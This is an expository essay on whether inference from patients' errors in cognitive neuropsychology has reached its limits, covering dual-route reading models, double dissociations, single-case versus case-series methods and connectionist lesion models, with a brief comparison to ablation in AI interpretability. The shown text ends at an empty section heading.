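# Did inference from errors in cognitive neuropsychology reach its limits?

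## How errors after brain damage were used to infer the parts of the mind

Cognitive neuropsychologists study people with impaired cognition, usually after a stroke, a head injury or the onset of dementia, to learn how normal cognition works. They give a patient a long series of tests, record which abilities the patient has lost and kept, and look closely at the mistakes. From these results they infer what components the mind had before the damage. This is a form of error-based inference, which means working out how a system is built from the pattern of its mistakes. Psychologists used it to develop influential theories of reading and memory from the 1960s onwards, and have since argued about whether it reached its limits.

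Cognitive neuropsychology is less concerned with the brain than its name suggests. In *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on* (2006), Caramazza and Coltheart, both leading figures in the field, class it as a branch of psychology because it seeks a functional architecture, meaning the processing components and connections a mind uses, described without reference to the brain. Locating those components in the brain is a task for cognitive neuroscience. They report no agreement on whether an answer to either question constrains the other.

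### YACHT and SHUP

Reading aloud is the clearest example of this method. Leff and Starrfelt (2014) point out in *Alexia* that psychologists developed their models of normal reading largely to explain how reading breaks down after brain damage.

Most literate adults can read aloud both irregular words such as YACHT and invented words such as SHUP without noticing any difference. The usual rules of English spelling would make YACHT rhyme with "matched", so a reader can get it right only by already knowing the word. Readers have no stored pronunciation for SHUP and have to work one out from the letters. After brain damage, some patients have more trouble with irregular words than with invented ones, and others show the reverse. *The evolution of cognitive models* (Price, 2018) uses this contrast to introduce the idea that readers have two routes from print to speech.

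Coltheart (2006), in *Dual route and connectionist models of reading*, explains how the two routes work. The lexical route finds the letter string in a mental lexicon, the reader's store of known words, and retrieves the pronunciation that goes with it. The non-lexical route bypasses the lexicon and turns letters into sounds by rule, working from left to right. A regular word such as MAID comes out right either way. SAID comes out right only through the lexicon, since by rule it would rhyme with "maid". The theory therefore makes definite predictions about what a patient will say when one route fails and the other still works:

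| Printed item | Lexical route damaged | Non-lexical route damaged |
|---|---|---|
| YACHT | wrong, rhymes with "matched" | correct |
| MAID | correct | correct |
| SHUP | correct | wrong, or no answer |

Price credits the two-route model to a 1973 paper by John Marshall and Freda Newcombe. According to *"Patterns of paralexia" revisited* (Lambon Ralph and Ellis, 1997), that paper described three reading disorders: surface dyslexia, in which patients read irregular words by rule; deep dyslexia, in which they replace a word with one related in meaning; and visual dyslexia, in which they say a word that looks like the one on the page. Neither of the other two is the exact opposite of surface dyslexia. For that pattern, in which patients have trouble reading invented words but can still read most real words, Castles cites a 1979 report by Beauvois and Dérouesné. The early case for a reading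 route that doesn't use letter-sound rules therefore seems to have relied on the meaning-related errors of deep dyslexia, which a count of right and wrong answers would not have distinguished from other errors.

### What the kind of mistake adds

Suppose two patients each misread 40 out of 100 irregular words. If one reads STEAK as "steek" and the other reads it as "beef", they probably have different impairments, even though their scores are the same.

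Some patients with brain damage read STEAK as "steek". *Surface dyslexia* (1983), by Coltheart, Masterson and colleagues, described two patients who made mistakes of this kind, such as reading BROAD as "brode". The spelling rules give these pronunciations, which suggests that the patients could still apply the rules but had lost access to the whole word. Comprehension tests supported this. The patients often confused words that sound alike in British speech, taking SOAR ("saw") for a tool that cuts and ROUTE ("root") for part of a tree. Such a patient could read SOAR aloud correctly and still misunderstand it, because the meaning came from the sound and the spelling no longer helped to distinguish it from "saw".

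Errors of meaning support a different inference. *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Paralexia* (Marshall and Newcombe, 1966) describes a man with a gunshot injury, known in the later literature as GR, whose misreadings were mostly of this type. He read DAUGHTER as "sister" and GUILTY as "hangman". The philosopher Martin Davies explains the inference in *Double Dissociation* (2010). "Hangman" shares no sounds with "guilty", so GR cannot have been sounding the word out. Yet his answer was hardly random, so he must have got some of the meaning from the letters themselves.

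Theories of reading at the time held that readers had to turn print into sound before they could get at its meaning. When Newcombe first told Marshall that one of her ex-servicemen had read CANARY as "parrot", Marshall replied that such an error was "impossible" and that she must be mistaken. The anecdote, which Davies repeats, illustrates why single patients carried such weight, since one man making one kind of error was enough to cast doubt on the standard theory.

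The type of error a patient makes narrows down the possible causes, but researchers need further tests to identify the right one. Price, who began as a volunteer screening stroke patients in London hospitals, learned that the same symptom can arise from a breakdown at different stages. She and Glyn Humphreys found that patients who read letter by letter might have a problem with visual attention or with taking in several visual features at once. Caramazza and Hillis had already reported in 1990 that two patients can both make errors of meaning without having damage to the same process.

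### Dissociations, and the diagrams drawn from them

A patient shows a dissociation when damage has impaired one ability and spared another, or impaired it much less. A dissociation alone is weak evidence that the two abilities depend on separate components. Davies takes an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, in which a patient can read common words but fails on rare ones. The patient need not have lost a component for rare words, because rare words are harder and any damage to reading will affect them first.

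A double dissociation is a pair of patients, one with ability A impaired and B spared, the other with the reverse. Such a pair makes it much less plausible that the first patient fails at A only because A is harder. If irregular words were just harder to read than invented ones, no patient should find invented words harder. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955 when he was trying to find out where in the brain a function lay, so he required that the two patients have damage in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists dropped that requirement because they wanted to identify components of the mind.

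Davies argues that a double dissociation supports separate components in the way evidence supports any scientific theory, because they are the best available explanation for it. Teuber's phrase "conclusive proof" was too strong, and later computer models added rival explanations. Even so, a double dissociation is stronger evidence than finding that two impairments occur together, because two separate components may lie next to each other in the brain, where one injury will usually damage both.

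The other famous pair of patients came from memory research. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, patient HM could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, which is normal, but could not commit new events to long-term memory. In the dominant model of the 1960s, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. HM fitted this model well enough, because he had lost the later stage. Patient KF did not fit it, because he could recall only the first of two digits yet learned new material at a normal rate. Elizabeth Warrington described him to Shallice, who told her that such a case was "theoretically impossible". Their papers on KF moved opinion towards a model in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

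Researchers drew such conclusions as box-and-arrow models, diagrams that show processing components and the routes between them but not how each component computes. They added boxes as they studied new patients. The mental lexicon began as one box in the two-route diagram of reading, but Coltheart argues that the patient evidence requires splitting it into three, for the spellings, sounds and meanings of words. Some people with dementia have lost much of their knowledge of what words mean but can still tell real printed words from invented ones and pronounce words normally. People with anomia, a difficulty in finding words, may recognise and understand a printed word but be unable to recall its pronunciation. People with surface dyslexia have lost knowledge of the spellings.

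### What the inference takes for granted

Getting from a damaged mind to a normal one takes three assumptions.

- The mind has separable components, each of which does a somewhat independent job.
- All neurologically normal people share one functional architecture, however much they differ in how well its parts work.
- Damage removes or impairs parts of that architecture and does not build new ones.

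Leading researchers disagree about how separable the components must be. Coltheart accepts the strong version of modularity that the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out in 1983, while Caramazza requires only that the mind have components. Ordinary experimental psychology also needs the assumption of a shared architecture, since averaging results across healthy volunteers would make no sense without it. The third assumption, which Coltheart calls subtractivity, is that brain damage does not add new components. This can hold even when patients find ways around their difficulties, because a workaround may use existing components in a new way. Workarounds still make the evidence harder to interpret, since Price found that two patients with the same underlying deficit could adopt different strategies and so behave quite differently.

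These assumptions also explain why so much of the work consists of single-case studies, which draw inferences from one patient's full pattern of performance. Caramazza and Coltheart argue that if a model has *n* components and *m* pathways, and damage can affect each independently, there are 2^(*n*+*m*) possible patterns of intact and damaged parts. A diagram with seven boxes and eight arrows allows 32,768. Two patients will therefore almost never have exactly the same pattern, and an average over patients with different patterns describes none of them. Caramazza and Coltheart put the chance that the next patient matches the last at 1 in 2^(*n*+*m*). This is surely too low, because it treats every pattern as equally likely, when a stroke tends to destroy neighbouring tissue together. But matched groups would still be hard to find unless the true chance were far higher.

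On this view, a single patient can still count against a general theory, because the theory is meant to hold for everyone. If the theory implies that a certain pattern of errors can never occur, one well-documented case of that pattern is enough to count against the theory.

### From the diagram-makers to 1984

Neurologists were using this method in the second half of the nineteenth century, about a century before its revival. Paul Broca reported that patients with damage towards the front of the left hemisphere had more difficulty producing speech than understanding it, and Karl Wernicke described the opposite in patients with damage further back. Ludwig Lichtheim combined the two findings in a diagram that linked a store for the sounds of words to a store for the movements of speech. In 1891 Jules Dejerine added a store for how words look, to account for people who could no longer read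 but could still speak and write. Neurologists who worked this way became known as "diagram-makers".

The diagram-makers also assigned their boxes to places in the brain, and Caramazza and Coltheart blame their downfall on this. They argue that the diagrams were good enough for current ones to build on, but that the failed attempt to localise the components exposed the work to attack from neurologists such as Henry Head, whose criticism appeared in 1926. Meanwhile, behaviourism, which rejected explanations based on hidden mental processes, was displacing cognitive psychology. The work almost disappeared for half a century. This history suits Caramazza and Coltheart, who want to keep theories of the mind separate from theories of the brain. Price, who doesn't share that aim, gives the early anatomists somewhat more credit.

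The revival began after psychologists in the 1950s and 1960s had made it respectable again to describe the mind as a processor of information. Later researchers followed the pattern of Marshall and Newcombe's papers on reading and Warrington and Shallice's on memory, and most left anatomy out. According to Price, they did so because brain scans before the 1990s were rarely precise enough to separate the regions that mattered, and because damage to the same place did not reliably produce the same deficit. She shows modern scans of two patients with damage to the left angular gyrus, a region that Dejerine had tied to reading. One has difficulty reading and writing, while the other, whose injury is slightly larger, has no reading impairment.

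The first conference devoted to the field, on deep dyslexia, met in Oxford in 1979. The journal *Cognitive Neuropsychology* followed in 1984. In its first issue, Coltheart gave the field the aims of testing models of normal cognition against the exact performance of patients and using those models to explain what had gone wrong in each patient and what remained intact.

### Four things "reached its limits" can mean

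Twenty years later the same journal published a review titled "Does cognitive neuropsychology have a future?" People who doubt that it does may have different complaints, and evidence for one complaint often doesn't support another.

The complaint may be a logical one, that no error pattern could decide between the remaining theories. *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1994) asks what the method would leave unresolved even if all its assumptions were true. In reading, Price describes a simpler model that accounts for both the trouble with YACHT and the trouble with SHUP without separate pathways for known words and for rules. If this model and the two-pathway theory also predicted the same results for every other error a patient could make, studying more patients would not help to choose between them.

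Even if the evidence picks out the right model, that model may explain too little. Price observes that "orthographic processing", a label in most models of reading, means only processing related to written text. The label doesn't specify what the processing is, or whether the reader uses it for anything besides text.

Another possibility is that researchers learn less from each new patient than from the last. GR and KF each upset a dominant theory, while later cases often led researchers to divide a known disorder more finely. Caramazza and Coltheart describe how Broca's aphasia was split into separate problems with understanding and producing sentences. The production problem was then split again, because some patients lost the small grammatical words and others the word endings. Caramazza and Coltheart count this as progress, but a reader could also see it as evidence that new cases were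 adding less.

Finally, researchers may have left the field for reasons of career, funding or reputation, which can happen even when a method is sound. Davies worries about this. In his view, cognitive neuropsychologists never relied on the faulty rule that a double dissociation proves separate components, but many people believe they did, and that belief alone harms the field.

The same question now arises in research on artificial neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. Researchers can test such an explanation by ablation, or lesioning, which means switching off or overwriting part of the network to see what changes. Neuropsychologists had to work with whatever injury a stroke or a bullet had caused, but a researcher with access to a network can choose which part to damage, repeat the test and then restore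 the part. Undamaged AI models also make some mistakes reliably, and researchers may be tempted to treat these as evidence of what happens inside the models. In both cases the researcher infers parts from errors, and so needs some version of the old assumptions, starting with the assumption that the network has separable parts. If the work on patients slowed down because informative cases were rare and their injuries untidy, ablation may overcome the problem, but cleaner damage will not be enough if the work slowed down because error patterns could not distinguish between theories.

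## The case that the method is sound and still productive

Caramazza set out the reasoning behind single-case studies in papers of 1984 and 1986, and defenders of cognitive neuropsychology still rely on it. In *Theoretical and Methodological Considerations in Aphasia Research and Practice* (1986), he held that researchers can draw valid inferences about normal language from language disorders only by studying patients one at a time rather than in groups.

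### How one patient can refute a theory

For example, a patient who could read irregular words like YACHT and nonwords like SHUP but kept failing on regular words like MAID would refute the two-route theory of reading. Reading both YACHT and SHUP requires both routes, and either route can handle MAID, so no combination of damage to the two routes would explain the failure.

Caramazza and Coltheart compare this to the study of snowflakes. One theory of how snow crystals form predicts that they can have three, six or twelve sides but never five. A single five-sided crystal would refute that prediction, so testing it doesn't require a representative sample of snowflakes.

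This only works when there is a firm prediction to contradict. In *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*, the neuropsychologist Elkhonon Goldberg accepts that showing something exists matters a great deal if most people thought it impossible. Otherwise he finds such a proof of limited use, because it doesn't establish that the pattern holds for most people. GR and KF meet Goldberg's condition, since experts had called both cases impossible. Even then, the theory may survive in some form. The philosopher Victoria McGeer (2007), in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*, points out that when a patient doesn't fit a theory, psychologists are more likely to amend it than to abandon it.

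### Counting the patterns of damage

Caramazza and Coltheart also use snowflakes to explain why they don't study groups of patients. They think only patients with the same pattern of damage belong in a group, and a model with a total of 20 boxes and arrows allows 2^20 (1,048,576) patterns.

The number of patterns is correct, but the chance of a match is one in 1,048,576 only if every part has an even chance of damage and the parts fail independently. If each part instead had a one-in-ten chance of damage, still independently, two patients who both had some damage would match about once in 190 comparisons, usually because both had lost the same single part.

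The parts also do not fail independently, since a stroke damages tissue that shares a blood supply. Saleh, Shiran and colleagues, in *Cerebral Achromatopsia Secondary to Posterior Cerebral Artery Stroke*, note that a stroke in the artery supplying the back of the brain usually causes blindness in half the visual field or difficulty with reading, while only some patients lose colour vision. Rauscher, Plant and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Non-Opponent Coding of Colour Information in Human Visual Cortex*, describe another cluster, in which damage to the underside of the brain towards the back leaves people unable to recognise faces and often unable to see colour. If the 20 parts of the model fell into five clusters that always failed together, there would be only 32 patterns. Real damage lies between fully independent failure and fixed clusters, and some patients do escape the usual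 combination.

Two other arguments favour the single-case study. The first is that damage is often partial, so there are more possible patterns of impairment than a count of intact and damaged parts suggests. The second is that the only way to find out whether two patients have the same impairment is to test each thoroughly, by which time the researcher has two single-case studies and gains little by averaging them. The second argument requires only that patients with the same diagnosis may differ in ways that matter to the theory, whatever the odds that two of them have the same impairment.

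Another weak point Goldberg identifies is that generalising from one patient depends heavily on assuming that people share the same cognitive architecture. Ordinary experimental psychology makes the same assumption, but one person with an unusual mind has little effect on the result of an experiment with forty volunteers, while a single-case study of that person would be misleading. The best protection is to find the same pattern in other patients.

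### Agrammatism and the question of where to stop

Caramazza and Coltheart say that cognitive neuropsychologists study symptoms, such as the loss of word endings, rather than syndromes, which are sets of symptoms that tend to occur together. A syndrome may have no single cause in the mind, since one injury often damages neighbouring components.

Their main example is agrammatism, the loss of grammatical structure in speech, which is typical of Broca's aphasia. In 1976 Caramazza and Edgar Zurif attributed Broca's aphasia to damage in a single grammatical system that people use both to understand and to construct sentences. If so, the two abilities should fail together. Researchers then found that either could fail without the other. By 1985 Caramazza was arguing, with Rita Berndt, that the disorder had several components.

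Researchers then divided impaired sentence construction into two problems, one with function words such as "the" and "of" and the other with endings such as "-ed" and "-ing". They can now ask which theories of sentence construction allow these problems to occur separately. The same question would make little sense for Broca's aphasia as a whole, because patients with that diagnosis have different impairments.

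Caramazza and Coltheart see a use for syndromes and small groups when a field is new. Marshall and Newcombe began by dividing reading disorders into types, and later researchers subdivided these types. Caramazza and Coltheart consider a field mature when its researchers study individual symptoms.

This raises the worry that the splitting could continue indefinitely. Caramazza and Coltheart quote Laurel Buxbaum on neglect, a disorder in which patients fail to attend to one side of space: "nearly every possible fractionation of the disorder has been reported". If every combination of symptoms eventually turns up, any theory that rules one out will fail, and the surviving theory may just be the one with the most parts.

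As McGeer describes the defenders' view, components contain smaller components, and the division stops in principle at tasks so basic that they have no cognitive parts. But it is hard to tell when researchers have reached such a task. If no patient has shown one part of a symptom without the rest, the symptom may be basic, or such a patient may not have been found yet.

A more useful question is whether each split rules out a theory that someone had reason to believe. The first split in agrammatism did, since it overturned Caramazza's own proposal. Caramazza and Coltheart ask which theories the split between function words and endings excludes, but they don't name one. Their example therefore shows only that splitting can be progress.

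Defenders of the method have a better example in LB, a patient with a spelling disorder whom Caramazza and Gabriele Miceli described in 1990. LB often wrote a wrong letter or swapped two letters, but consonants replaced only consonants and vowels replaced only vowels. An English speaker with the same problem might write CABIN as "cadin" but not as "caoin". Caramazza and Miceli traced the errors to the graphemic buffer, which temporarily stores a word's letters during writing. If the buffer held only the letters and their order, vowels should sometimes have replaced consonants. They inferred that it also records which positions are for consonants and which are for vowels.

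Shallice had suggested that evidence from patients was too noisy to show more than the general layout of components. The case of the patient LB is a good reason to doubt this, because his spelling errors revealed something about what one component contains that a count of right and wrong spellings would have missed. According to Caramazza and Coltheart, later studies have widely confirmed the conclusion drawn from his errors.

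### Patients who cannot see motion

In 2017 the journal *Cognitive Neuropsychology* devoted a special issue to what the field had achieved. The issue grew out of a workshop in honour of Caramazza that included many people who had worked with him, so the contributors were hardly neutral. In *Theoretical and methodological issues for twenty-first century cognitive neuropsychology*, the editors, Mahon and Costa, call research on patients one of the most powerful ways to study the structure of the mind and say that its logic has needed no substantial revision.

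Medina and Fischer-Baum (2017), in *Single-case cognitive neuropsychology in the age of big data*, list "textbook" cases that changed theories of memory, language, reading, attention and the visual control of movement. The most recent case dates from 1995, so the list is better evidence that the method has worked than that it is still productive. They accept that fewer researchers now use the method. But Caramazza, in *What is Cognitive Neuropsychology Good For*, still considers it a "privileged window" onto parts of the mind that are hard to study in other ways.

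For vision, Mahon and Costa refer readers to a paper in the issue by McCloskey and Chaisilprungraung, who argue that researchers widely accept evidence from patients in practice, and that objections raised in the abstract rarely come up in discussions of actual cases. They make this argument instead of defending the method's logic again, and one of their examples is akinetopsia, the loss of the ability to see motion.

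The best-known patient with akinetopsia is LM, whom Josef Zihl and colleagues described in 1983. She had damage on both sides of the brain, outside the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. *Life in stop motion*, a review of the condition, explains that people with it can see stationary objects, but that moving ones seem to jump from place to place or appear as a series of still pictures. They find it hard to pour water or drive.

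A person with akinetopsia can see an object in one place and then in another without seeing it move. This suggests that seeing motion requires some processing of its own, beyond noticing that an object has changed place. The deficit could also occur because motion is harder to see than a stationary object, but other patients count against this explanation. George Riddoch described people with gunshot wounds to the primary visual cortex who were blind but could still see movement. Gordon Holmes described a patient who could see that an object was moving but not what the object was.

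*The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* notes that scientists accepted LM's case "without a murmur of dissent", in the words of the neurobiologist Semir Zeki, but they were already prepared for it. Experiments on healthy observers had revealed much about how people see motion, and there was substantial evidence that the brain processes motion signals separately. LM's case provided a missing connection between findings that already supported the same conclusion.

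Zeki (1990), in *A century of cerebral achromatopsia*, argues that for most of a century neurologists dismissed cases of colour vision lost through damage to the cortex because the prevailing ideas about vision left no room for a part of the cortex specialised for colour. He rules out poor evidence as the reason, since scientists later accepted the same evidence they had once rejected. His account weakens the argument from acceptance, because scientists may accept a case when it fits what they already believe. But it also helps the method's defenders, because the patients were a better guide to colour vision than the theories were.

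Later studies of colour loss found that some patients cannot tell the colour of a shape from the colour of its background, yet see the shape without effort even when it differs from the background only in colour. Few people would have guessed this from their own experience of seeing. *Translucence perception is not dependent on cortical areas critical for processing colour* cites this finding as an example of how functions within vision can be impaired separately in unexpected ways.

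### Whether facts about the brain should constrain the theory

Cases like LM's involve both a brain injury and a change in what a person can do, but some defenders think only the change in ability matters to a theory of cognition. In a 2004 article that McGeer quotes, Coltheart compares the mind to software and argues that no fact about brain activity could confirm or refute a model of how the mind processes information. He says examining a computer's hardware reveals nothing important about its programs, because the same program can run on very different machines. He adds that researchers must know what the mind's components are before they can look for them in the brain.

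Caramazza takes a milder view. In 1992 he wrote that neuroscience was worth pursuing and could help psychologists, but that evidence from behaviour could by itself support a theory of cognition.

McGeer rejects both versions. She agrees that one program can run on different machines, but points out that different programs can also do the same job, so behaviour may not show which one a person is using. Patients' errors don't remove the problem, because a theorist can often keep a favoured architecture by changing the assumptions about what the injury damaged. As for the order of work, a full explanation of how the brain recognises faces must say what recognising faces involves, but researchers may discover what it involves and how the brain does it together.

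Her main example is Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder. People with it struggle with numbers, planning and many spatial tasks, but score in the normal range on many standard tests of face recognition. Psychologists took this to mean that the face-recognition system of people with the syndrome had developed normally. Recordings of brain activity suggested that it had not, because adults with Williams syndrome showed less specialisation for upright faces than other people and relied less on the right side of the brain. Autistic people, who do badly on many face tests, showed a similar pattern.

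More detailed behavioural tests then also revealed a difference. Most adults recognise a face largely by how its features are arranged, which is why an upside-down face is so hard to recognise. People with Williams syndrome do poorly on tasks that depend on this arrangement, and turning a face upside down affects them less. They seem to get their good scores by relying more on individual features. The original tests did not detect this because they measured only how well people recognised faces.

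This is a good argument for looking at the brain, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Caramazza. The brain recordings gave researchers a reason to doubt the first interpretation, but they identified what was different through behavioural tests. Caramazza had said that a real difference in processing must show up somewhere in behaviour, and here it did. Williams syndrome affects the brain from the start of development, whereas an adult who has a stroke had a normal mind beforehand. McGeer suspects that patterns of lost and spared abilities may be just as misleading after a stroke, but the face studies don't show this. They are evidence against drawing the same inferences from developmental disorders, which Caramazza and Coltheart include in their definition of the field.

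Medina and Fischer-Baum partly answer the charge of ignoring the brain. They quote Caramazza's 1992 statement that advances in cognitive science and neuroscience would be "mutually constraining". They also say that Coltheart, in his later challenge to brain imaging, asked only whether it had informed theories of cognition, not whether it could. Their account is mostly fair to Caramazza, although McGeer quotes him as saying in the same article that in the end only patients' performance is relevant to inferences about cognitive processing. But it doesn't fit what Coltheart wrote in 2004, when he said that facts about brain activity could not inform such theories at all.

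In practice, many defenders have given up the strict separation. Mahon and Costa report that *Cognitive Neuropsychology* now publishes studies using brain data from healthy people, as long as they advance a theory of cognition. Medina and Fischer-Baum give the example of BL, a patient who was blind in the upper left part of his visual field and saw objects near the blind area as stretched. Scans showed that his primary visual cortex was intact but the fibres carrying signals to it were damaged. When researchers showed him something in the lower left of his visual field, all of the primary visual cortex on the right side responded, whereas in other people only the upper part did. The spread of activity matched the stretching BL described and suggested an explanation that his reports alone could not have provided. The finding also means that researchers cannot assume that a patient's undamaged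 cortex still works exactly as it did before the injury.

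## The case that box-and-arrow models stopped explaining

If undamaged parts of the brain can work differently after an injury, a patient's mistakes may not show what the injury removed. Kosslyn and Intriligator (1992), in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Plausible?*, made this one of their main objections to Caramazza. They accept "weak" cognitive neuropsychology, which requires a theory of normal cognition to account for what patients can and cannot do. They object to the "strong" version, which tries to work out the components of the mind from patients' behaviour alone. They compare it to sitting on a one-legged stool when two more legs, brain evidence and computer models, are available.

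### Two patients with more than one explanation

Their patient RV had damage to the left frontal lobe, and a scan showed low activity further back, in a region that helps people recognise shapes. When shapes were made by filling in squares of a grid, RV took longer to compare complex ones than simple ones, but healthy people did not. Complexity stopped mattering when the researchers removed the grid, and random lines scattered over the shapes didn't bring the effect back. Both results count against the explanation that RV had trouble taking in lines and corners and that the grid lines added to the load.

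Kosslyn and Intriligator think the injury had slowed the system that normally recognises shapes, so RV relied on an intact system that records locations. This system could treat a shape as a set of filled squares, but only if there was a grid, and it took longer when there were more squares. His odd results would then come from an intact system doing a task it does not normally do. They admit that other explanations are possible. The decisive tests were behavioural, as they were for Williams syndrome.

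Their other example is Caramazza's own patient NG, who misread the ends of words. She missed the bottom of a word printed vertically and the left side of a word printed in mirror image. She made the same kind of mistake when she heard a word spelled aloud and when she spelled one herself. Caramazza inferred that the mind represents the order of a word's letters separately from their position on the page, and that NG had a problem with the right half of this representation.

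Kosslyn and Intriligator suggest instead that NG stopped scanning too soon because she underestimated how long words were. To explain her spelling errors, they must also assume that she pictured words in her mind, even easy ones, and scanned the picture. Caramazza's account doesn't need this assumption. But NG also ignored the right half of some objects, which damage to a representation of spelling would not explain. Timing her responses might have helped decide between the two accounts, but Caramazza and Hillis had apparently recorded only her errors.

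Caramazza defended inferences from patients on practical grounds, arguing that they are justified if they lead to insights about normal cognition. Kosslyn and Intriligator reply that very few insights have come from patients alone. GR and KF don't refute this claim. Both patients showed that a theory was wrong without establishing the right one, so they are examples of the weak version. LB is a better counterexample, because LB's spelling errors revealed something about the contents of one component.

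### Harley's review

In 2004, after the publication of a handbook of cognitive neuropsychology, the psychologist Trevor Harley wrote a review asking whether the field had a future. Lambon Ralph (2004), in *Reconnecting Cognitive Neuropsychology*, describes the review as a provocative enquiry into the assumptions behind single-case studies, with a rather negative conclusion. Harley also had little faith in computer models, raising the complaint that they are flexible enough to explain any data, and he doubted that the location of an injury told researchers much about cognition.

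The journal printed several replies, including Coltheart's *Brain imaging, connectionism, and cognitive neuropsychology* (2004) and Shallice's *On Harley on Rapp* (2004). Lambon Ralph was more hopeful than Harley, provided that researchers combined computer models, brain imaging and larger numbers of patients. He asked how the boxes and arrows work, and whether every new dissociation would still require a new box if researchers knew the answer. If not, some of the diagrams are wrong as well as incomplete.

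### Patterson and Plaut's three charges

Karalyn Patterson and David Plaut made the broadest attack in *Shallow Draughts Intoxicate the Brain* (2009). They wrote that decades of work had produced "a catalogue of fascinating and highly selective deficits" but little understanding of how the brain performs cognitive tasks. They questioned studying patients as single cases, treating dissociations as the most important evidence, and drawing diagrams of the mind without specifying how the components work. They suspected that all three practices came from too strong a belief in narrow, separate modules.

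The objection to single-case studies holds only if one patient cannot show something important. A good candidate is how performance changes as damage gets worse, because a person with a stable injury shows performance at only one level of damage. The critics therefore prefer a case series, in which researchers give many patients the same tests and analyse each patient individually.

The patient JH had trouble reading invented words. Several case series had linked this trouble to a general difficulty with speech sounds, but JH showed no such difficulty, so he seemed to be the exception that refutes a theory. In *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies?*, Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut (2011) compared his score on one test of invented words with those of 12 patients in a case series. JH scored 58%, equal to the best of the 12, eight of whom scored below 33%. On other lists he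 scored as high as 84%. His reading problem may have been mild, and his difficulty with speech sounds too slight to detect. Because he was not part of the series, nobody could compare him with the others on the remaining tests.

A case series can also show how common a pattern is. One group of researchers screened 50 patients to find people with Broca's aphasia who handled irregular past tenses better than regular ones, and found ten. A study of just one of those ten would not have shown that most people with the diagnosis lack this pattern.

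Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut accept that one exception refutes a universal claim, but deny that one unusual patient refutes a model that predicts how two abilities will usually decline together. This is reasonable, but it makes such a model harder to refute. Three patients in their own study read better than their theory predicted. The researchers suggested that these patients had relied less on meaning when reading before their illness, but conceded that they had no evidence for this.

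They also describe a worry of their late colleague Eleanor Saffran, who had published many single-case studies herself. In the field's early years, a researcher could mention KF and everyone knew the case. Later there were too many patients for anyone to remember, and researchers had rarely given them the same tests, so two reports could seem to conflict without anyone being able to tell whether they did.

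The charge about dissociations holds only if they can arise without separate components, as some computer models suggest, or if researchers have neglected other useful evidence. The critics think associations, in which abilities fail together, are useful evidence. Most components contribute to more than one task, so any reasonable theory predicts some associations. Coltheart's two-route theory, for example, predicts that people who have lost their knowledge of spellings will both misread YACHT and struggle to tell real words from invented ones.

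Evidence from one patient can't establish an association, because neighbouring components often fail together. Testing more patients only partly solves this problem. If a disease regularly damages the same two regions, the abilities that depend on them will decline together even if they have nothing else in common. For a similar reason, Coltheart dismissed an association found in 51 people with dementia.

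### What a running model must specify

The objection to box-and-arrow diagrams is the most serious, because it would still apply if researchers had identified all the right components. A diagram of how people name pictures might have boxes for recognising the object, for its meaning and for the sound of its name. Researchers could predict from it that damage to the meaning box will impair naming, but not how badly, or what the patient will say instead.

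Someone who wants a computer to name the pictures has to decide these things. The critics mostly use connectionist models, which are networks of simple units whose learned connections carry out a task. Each unit has a level of activity, and each connection has a strength, or weight. A unit's activity depends on the activity of the units that feed into it, multiplied by the weights:

*a*ⱼ = *f*(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ)

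Here *a*ⱼ is the activity of unit *j*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit *i* to unit *j*, and *f* is a rule that converts the total into a level of activity.

The modeller must first choose representations, the patterns of activity that stand for things such as a dog or a cat. If the patterns for dog and cat overlap, damage to the network may make one more like the other, and the model will call a dog a cat. The modeller must also specify how the network learns. Typically it starts with random weights, and a training procedure adjusts them after each example to bring the output closer to the right answer. Words that appear often in training tend to survive damage better.

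The modeller can then remove units or connections in stages, testing the network after each one. This produces a curve for each task that shows how performance falls as damage increases. Lambon Ralph points out that testing such predictions requires a case series, since a single patient with a stable injury provides only one point on each curve.

Working models can also reveal effects that nobody would expect from a diagram. In a 1991 model by Martha Farah and James McClelland, one group of units stored what things look like and another stored what they are for. After severe damage to the visual units, the undamaged units no longer became properly active, because they had depended on input from the visual ones. With only a diagram to go by, a researcher who saw a patient with trouble in both kinds of knowledge would probably infer two injuries.

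Kosslyn and Intriligator give the example of a network that was trained to work out the shape of a surface from its shading and developed units that responded to the ends of lines. Damage to those units would presumably impair its ability to work out shape. Few psychologists who saw a patient with that impairment would guess that the damaged component detected the ends of lines.

### Equal loss of meaning, unequal loss of names

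Lambon Ralph, McClelland and colleagues (2001), in *No right to speak?*, followed 16 people with semantic dementia, a disease that shrinks the temporal lobes and gradually destroys knowledge of what words and objects mean. Everyone with the disease has trouble understanding words and naming things, but earlier reports had described two patterns. Some patients declined in both abilities together and often gave names related in meaning to the right one. In others, naming declined dramatically while comprehension declined much less.

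The first pattern looks like a loss of meaning. The second suggests a problem at a later stage, between knowing what something is and saying its name. A box-and-arrow diagram would need a second point of damage to explain these patients.

The 16 patients fell along a continuum in how badly they named things for a given level of comprehension, with a few extreme cases, rather than forming two distinct groups. Where they fell on it was related to which side of the brain had shrunk more. Naming and comprehension declined together in patients with more damage on the right, while naming was disproportionately poor in those with more damage on the left.

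The researchers then built a model with meaning units on both sides of a simulated brain and speech-sound units on the left. The meaning units on the left had stronger connections to the speech-sound units than those on the right did. When they damaged the meaning units more on one side than the other, the model reproduced both patterns of decline.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 meaning units, half on each side. Comprehension depends only on how many survive, but the left half normally provides three-quarters of the input to speech. Losing 40 units from either side leaves comprehension at 60%. Speech still receives 80% of its usual input if all 40 were on the right, but only 40% if they were on the left. Two patients could therefore understand words equally well but differ greatly in naming, with no damage to any later stage.

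Lambon Ralph, McClelland and colleagues concluded that a loss of meaning could account for the full range of naming problems in these patients. The model shows that one deficit can produce this variation, but the patients may have had more than one. Shrinkage on the left might also damage a separate stage that turns meanings into spoken words, which would produce the same link with the left side. Still, poor naming with relatively good comprehension is no longer enough reason to infer a second deficit.

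### Coltheart's reply

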